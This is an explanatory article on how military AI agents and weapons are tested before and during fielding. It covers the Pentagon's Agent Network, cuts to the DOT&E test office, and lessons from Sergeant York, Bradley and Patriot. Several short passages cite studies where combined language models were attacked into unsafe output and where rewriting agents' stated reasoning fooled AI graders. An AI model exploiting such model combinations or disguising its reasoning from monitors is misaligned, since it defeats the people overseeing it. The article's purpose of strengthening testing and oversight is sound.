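The first assumption fails in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose that an hour before the main attack, an agent recommends moving two units, one that repairs vehicles and one that protects the attack. A tester who sorts recommendations by type would put both under "move a unit" and might check only the repair unit's move, which is harmless.

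In discussing composability, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models that each produced unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately. An attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The models were not working as a military team, so this figure cannot be used to estimate the risk for such a team, but the experiment shows that testing models separately can badly understate the risk of combining them.

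Variation between runs matters even for a single agent. If an agent recommends a wrong target in one run in 50 on a given case, testers who run the case once have a 98 per cent chance of missing the fault. They need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public test methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the system is reliable in command and control". They think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim if the methods mature.

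Testers can limit their claim about the system to one role, such as proposing air-defence radars in a named region as targets, using three listed sources. Developers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather their cars are designed for. A military role is harder to define because an enemy will try to create conditions outside it.

They can also judge the agent's whole path to a recommendation. If the agent proposes a real radar after reading the wrong file, a test of only the final answer would record a success and miss a fault that could produce a wrong target next time. Reading thousands of these paths takes a long time, so developers increasingly use other language models as graders. These graders also make mistakes. In one study cited in the review, researchers rewrote the agents' stated reasoning but left their actions alone, and the graders' false-positive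 rates rose by up to 90 per cent.

Some rules can be written as programs that block an action before it takes effect. A program could stop any nomination whose newest image is more than 30 days old, or whose coordinates fall near a listed school. Testers can check such a program thoroughly, much as engineers can prove that the patrol drone's border monitor works correctly. However, the program would still allow the nomination of an unlisted school.

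The last of the four claims is about variation. Testers can run each case many times from the same starting point and report the range of results. Users will then know how much two runs may differ and can recognise a real change later.

Some evidence can come only from use, because the agent's stored notes keep growing. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and periodically giving it the same inputs as the fielded one. A growing difference between their answers would show that the old test results were becoming less useful. Officials could also give each approval an expiry date and make a named person responsible for renewing it. Many of the proposed methods exist only in early research papers, and nobody has validated them for military command. The study did not assess how to demonstrate that people can supervise an agent, which it calls the largest gap.

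### What Agent Network would have to show

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. It builds on Palantir's work for Maven. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but the announcement describes no tests.

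The statement about selection is true in the sense that a commander makes the final choice. But agents that reduce thousands of objects to three options have already excluded the rest. Testers would need a record of the options commanders saw, and of what the agents left out and why.

To support the promise, the Pentagon would first have to define what the agents may do and which sources they may use. Testers would then need to measure error rates on independent scenes with realistic base rates, test the agents with planted outdated records, and run each case repeatedly. They would also need to compare how officers perform with and without the agents, including in cases where the agents are wrong.

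MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the network's first uses. Testers can score predictions against past events, for example by giving the agents only the data available before a launcher moved and comparing their prediction with where it went. They would have less of this evidence in war, because if a launcher is struck before it moves, they can't learn where it would have gone.

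The Pentagon does not appear to have published a test plan or any results for Agent Network. According to War on the Rocks, it missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and has said nothing about their progress. Testing may be under way in secret, but the testers would have no binding procedures written for language models, because Manual 5000.101 does not yet cover generative AI.

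Testers may also have little time. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of their release, and each new model makes the agents a different system to test. If each of 200 cases were run 149 times, at five minutes a run, 100 copies working in parallel would finish in about 25 hours. The trials with people would take much longer. Twenty officers who each worked through all 200 cases, at half an hour a case, would need two and a half working weeks, and the results would then have to be analysed and any faults corrected.

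## Can use in war replace testing before fielding?

The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new AI models leaves testers little time before troops receive them. Some officials think troops will learn more about a weapon by using it in exercises and combat than testers could learn beforehand. Their opponents want independent tests first, because any remaining fault could harm soldiers and civilians.

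### The case for fielding early

Enemies can change their equipment faster than testers finish a trial. If Russian units alter their jamming every three months, a drone that takes six months to pass a test against the current jammers will be two changes behind when it reaches the front. The analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation, hit about 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but that the rate fell to 6 per cent within six weeks as Russia adapted its jamming.

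Test ranges are also out of date. Jones (2025) argues in *After DOT&E*, a paper for the Energetics Technology Center, that many new munitions fly too fast or too far for ranges and instruments built during the Cold War. Forces can instead learn from using cheap weapons in combat, because they can afford to let many fail. Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, cost a few hundred dollars each. Crews tell the makers what went wrong, and workshops change radios and software within days or weeks. When jamming became too strong, both sides began to fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre instead of a radio link.

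Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Small drones nevertheless accounted for most of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Five drones, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success, have an 83 per cent chance of at least one hit and together cost far less than one guided missile. Ukraine's defence ministry still tests drones before approving them for official purchase, but under a shortened procedure.

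Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sees Ukraine as showing that a force needs a system built to adapt, rather than any one type of drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Marine Corps Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test autonomous weapons and show which ones to expand quickly. According to MeriTalk, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote in a letter of 19 October 2026, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They also promised not to declare any system ready "on paper", but did not specify when operational testing would begin. A longer extract in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry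 Role* describes operational units as "incubators" for the new weapons.

Jones is more cautious and does not propose combat as a substitute for testing. He objects to a single pass-or-fail test at the end of development, when changes cost most, and reports complaints from programme managers about late demands and unclear standards. He recommends testing continuously from the earliest design stage, with independent evaluators and honest reports to Congress. He also cites a 2015 GAO study as evidence against the claim that testers cause most delays. It found significant disputes between the test office (DOT&E) and fewer than 10 per cent of programmes, usually with modest effects on cost and schedule. Jones adds that programmes "often fail because systems do not work as intended".

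### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

Two American vehicles of the 1980s did much to strengthen the case for testing before fielding. The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun meant to travel with tanks and protect them from helicopters. Engineers put two 40-millimetre guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter on an old tank chassis. The Army ordered production in 1982, before development was finished. In one notorious incident, the radar identified a latrine's exhaust fan as a target. Jones writes that the gun fired at the fan, though in other accounts it only took aim.

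In 1985 soldiers took the Sergeant York through mock battles and fired it at drones. The test office concluded that it broke down too often and did not protect the troops it accompanied. It was somewhat better than the gun it was due to replace, but new Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond its range of about four kilometres. The Army and the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, had defended the gun for years, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. If the Army had fielded the gun first, it would have learned about the breakdowns, but probably not about the helicopters, because no Soviet helicopters were attacking American tanks.

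The Bradley infantry carrier was already in service when Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer at the Pentagon, asked the Army to test it more harshly by firing Soviet-type anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. In his memoir *The Pentagon Wars*, Burton accuses the Army's laboratory of using weak warheads and filling fuel tanks with water in early trials. The laboratory preferred to fire at separate parts of the vehicle and calculate the rest, partly because a burnt-out Bradley would contain little evidence of how the fire had started. Burton's superiors tried to transfer him, and members of Congress intervened.

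Burton was a party to the dispute, but the results supported his main point. Shots at loaded vehicles showed that one hit could set off fuel and ammunition and kill the people inside. The Army added armour and liners to catch fragments, and changed where crews stored ammunition. The laboratory was also partly right, since shots at separate parts help engineers find a cause, but they can't show how a fire spreads from one part to the next.

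Congress passed the law creating the test office in 1983, before the decisive tests of either vehicle, although Jones presents the two disputes as reasons Congress created it. The Bradley dispute led to another law, on live fire testing, which DOT&E dates to 1986.

### Patriot in 1991

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired dozens of modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries tried to stop them. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed success rates of more than 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 per cent in Israel. In April 1992 it lowered these figures to more than 70 and more than 40 per cent. An Army general also explained that "intercepted" in the president's count meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in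 the sky.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis checked the claims against television footage. On many tapes the Patriot exploded hundreds of metres from the Scud, which flew on and hit the ground. Postol and Lewis found no clear case of a destroyed warhead and concluded that the success rate was very low, possibly zero.

The Army and Raytheon replied that television cameras were too slow to settle the matter. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at two kilometres a second travels 67 metres between frames, so a tape can miss the moment fragments strike it. This objection is good for close encounters, but not for those where the tape shows a gap of several hundred metres. A panel of physicists set up by the American Physical Society later reviewed the main technical criticisms and found none that invalidated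 the video analysis. The tapes still covered only some of the engagements, mostly in places where camera crews happened to be.

The Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in about 25 per cent of engagements. When GAO reviewed the Army's evidence in 1992, it found the strongest kind, such as radar data or recovered debris, for only about 9 per cent of engagements. Patriot may have succeeded in some of the others, but nobody had collected enough data to tell. In Saudi Arabia, investigators often reached impact sites days or weeks late, after people had cleared debris. American commanders had also decided not to attach data recorders to Patriot's computers because they feared a recorder might shut the system down.

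Iraqi engineers had lengthened their Scuds to increase the range, and many unexpectedly broke up as they fell. The warhead then spiralled down among fragments that acted as accidental decoys. Patriot's designers had first designed it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept shorter-range missiles, so its earlier tests offered little guidance.

The war also revealed a software fault. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored one tenth as a binary number that was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 continuous hours, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels nearly 700 metres in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time.

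Israeli crews reported the drift on 11 February, and programmers had a correction ready by 16 February. The correction reached the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, a day after a Scud that the battery failed to engage killed 28 American soldiers. Few peacetime programmes find and correct a fault in five days, which supports the argument for learning in use. But testers could have found the fault earlier, and at almost no cost, by leaving a battery switched on for four days.

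### What a tally of hits can hide

Ukraine has collected far more evidence from its drones than the Army collected from Patriot in 1991, and uses it to decide who receives equipment. Units upload videos of their strikes, officials check them and award points, and the units exchange the points for drones and other equipment. This resembles what West and Strasiser propose. The Ukrainian scheme rewards results, but videos of successful strikes do not show how many flights were needed to produce them. If one drone hit in 10 per cent of 1,000 flights and another hit in 40 per cent of 200, an official who counted videos would buy more of the worse drone, because it would have 100 videos and the better one 80.

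Counting every flight fixes that problem but not differences in conditions. Here are invented results for two drones:

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits in light jamming | 60 of 100 flights (60%) | 14 of 20 flights (70%) |
| Hits in heavy jamming | 2 of 20 flights (10%) | 20 of 100 flights (20%) |
| All flights | 62 of 120 (52%) | 34 of 120 (28%) |

Drone B is better in both conditions, but looks much worse overall because crews used it mostly where jamming was heavy. If nobody recorded the jamming, officials would reject the better drone. Crews could avoid this by choosing a drone at random for each mission that either could fly. Differences in pilots' skill can distort the comparison in the same way. Crews also need a second drone to see what happened, because an FPV drone's video feed usually ends at or before impact.

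Even when the armed forces have good records, independent evaluators may not see them. Ukrainian crews have used Patriot against Russian missiles since 2023, in some of the heaviest air defence fighting on record, but DOT&E writes that it "does not have access to the U.S. Army's data" it would need to assess Patriot there. Fielding a weapon early doesn't guarantee enough data either, as the office's incomplete evaluations for fiscal 2025 show.

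### The test office after the cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and keep no more than 15 military staff. Jones adds that the office had seven days to end contractor support and put surplus employees on leave. The stated aims were to save money, remove duplicate work and return the office to its legally required duties. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports cuts of about 74 per cent in staff and nearly 80 per cent in budget.

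Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned at Amy Henninger's nomination hearing that DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes, according to Breaking Defense. Henninger, the nominee for director, told senators she would press for automation wherever she could, but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). She took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*.

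GAO has since measured some of the effects. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and then rose to 45. The list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 to 173, though part of that drop came from merging entries rather than removing them. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on faster routes to fielding. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not confirm that this had happened.

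The available figures on testing show no clear decline yet. The share of programmes with adequate testing in fiscal 2025 was close to its earlier level, but only the last four months of that year came after the cuts. In missile defence, DOT&E's list of events shows that its staff observed 3 of 14 before June 2025 and 2 of 8 from June to September. These numbers are too small to show much, and both of the later events they observed were simulation runs. The office's figures also can't show how well anyone tested the programmes it no longer oversees.

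In August 2026 the office restricted its previously public reports to readers with a Pentagon identity card, so outsiders will find it harder to follow what happens next. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times. The concern is reasonable, but the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to explain the restriction.

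The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also reduces checks by setting up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute, according to War on the Rocks. The board cannot cancel the operational test that the law requires before full-rate production of a major weapon, but in principle it could waive many of the Pentagon's own rules, such as the detailed AI testing procedures in Manual 5000.101. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of waivers.

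War on the Rocks' commentary supports removing many of these barriers, but argues that the Pentagon also lacks the people and equipment to evaluate AI, a shortage that waivers can't fix. It adds that soldiers tend to bypass systems they don't trust. On this view, skipping a test can delay soldiers' actual use of a weapon even if it speeds up delivery.

### Which weapons can forces improve in use?

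The two positions suit different weapons. Learning in use works best when each trial is cheap, failures do little lasting harm, and troops use the weapon often.

| Weapon | Cost of a trial | Consequence of a failure | Frequency of use | Best main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone steered by a pilot | Hundreds of dollars | Usually the crew sends another | Thousands of flights a day in Ukraine | Use, with complete records |
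| New Patriot software | Little for a replay, millions of dollars for a live interceptor | A missile gets through, or a friendly aircraft is lost | Intense but irregular | Replays and live tests first, then combat data |
| Drone that selects its own targets | Possibly low | It may kill civilians or friendly troops | Possibly high | Tests for wrongful attacks, then use for the hit rate |
| Dark Eagle hypersonic missile | Tens of millions of dollars | The target survives and few missiles remain | Rare | Ground tests, models and a few flights |
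| Nuclear warhead | Policy rules out a full trial | The deterrent may fail in a crisis | None since 1945 | Laboratory experiments and old test data |

Price alone is a poor guide to whether a weapon can be tested in combat, because a $500 drone can still kill the passengers of a bus. Suppose a commander uses combat to test whether a self-targeting drone attacks fewer than one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. Showing this takes about 30,000 encounters without an error. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and nobody stops the trial, the drones will make about 30 wrongful attacks during those encounters, whereas on a test range the same attacks would hit dummies.

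Waiting also carries risks, especially for troops who are already under attack. If they have no defence against drones, a new jammer that works half the time may save lives, provided it doesn't disable their own radios. Testers could check for that interference in an afternoon. The case for fielding early is weaker for a replacement for equipment that already works, or for a weapon that nobody expects to use for years.

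A single policy for "autonomous systems" therefore covers too much. On 1 October the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous systems by fiscal 2028, including supply boats, breaching machines, combat vehicles and "fires" (artillery and similar weapons), according to The National Law Review. The Army can usually recover or replace a boat that loses its way, but it cannot undo an attack on the wrong target.

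### Fielding in stages

Armed forces can combine testing before fielding with use in war by first giving a weapon to a few units, under narrow limits, and expanding its use only if the results meet criteria set in advance. Tests before those units receive it still have to rule out obvious dangers, such as a warhead that explodes while its crew is handling it.

For example, a manufacturer might promise a 50 per cent hit rate for a drone that homes in by itself on a target its pilot has chosen, while the army considers anything near 25 per cent useless. Two companies of soldiers could make 40 flights between them, with the army buying more drones only if at least 15 hit. A drone as good as promised would pass 96 per cent of the time, and one with a 25 per cent hit rate would fail 95 per cent of the time.

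The army needs a separate rule for dangerous errors, such as grounding every drone after one strike on the wrong target. If the drone makes that error once in 100 flights on average, the chance that the first 40 flights pass without one is 67 per cent. In a second stage of 400 flights, the chance of at least one error is 98 per cent. The rule limits how many people a fault can harm, but it takes effect only after the first error, so testing before fielding has to make that error unlikely.

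Results also go out of date. Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent. If the first 100 shots hit at the earlier rate and the next 40 at the later one, the overall rate would still be about 52 per cent, which would satisfy a rule requiring 15 hits in 40. The army should therefore judge each new batch of shots separately and stop expanding use when the latest batch fails.

Staged fielding takes more organisation than handing out weapons. Every drone needs a recorder, and the results have to include every flight, even those that crash at launch. Someone other than the pilot has to establish what the drone hit. Units also need another weapon to fall back on, or commanders will be reluctant to ground the new one.

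The limits have to be specific. Four days before the Dhahran attack, the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could affect tracking, but did not say how many hours that meant. A message telling crews to restart the computer every eight hours might have saved the 28 soldiers killed in the attack.

Finally, someone independent of those who want to expand the weapon's use must have the power to stop it. DOT&E now intends to use data from early versions in the field along with test results, so it could take on this role for some programmes if it had enough staff and access to the data. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would instead create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to The National Law Review. The command would then judge weapons that it also wanted to field, unless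 Congress gave an outside evaluator the power to stop them.
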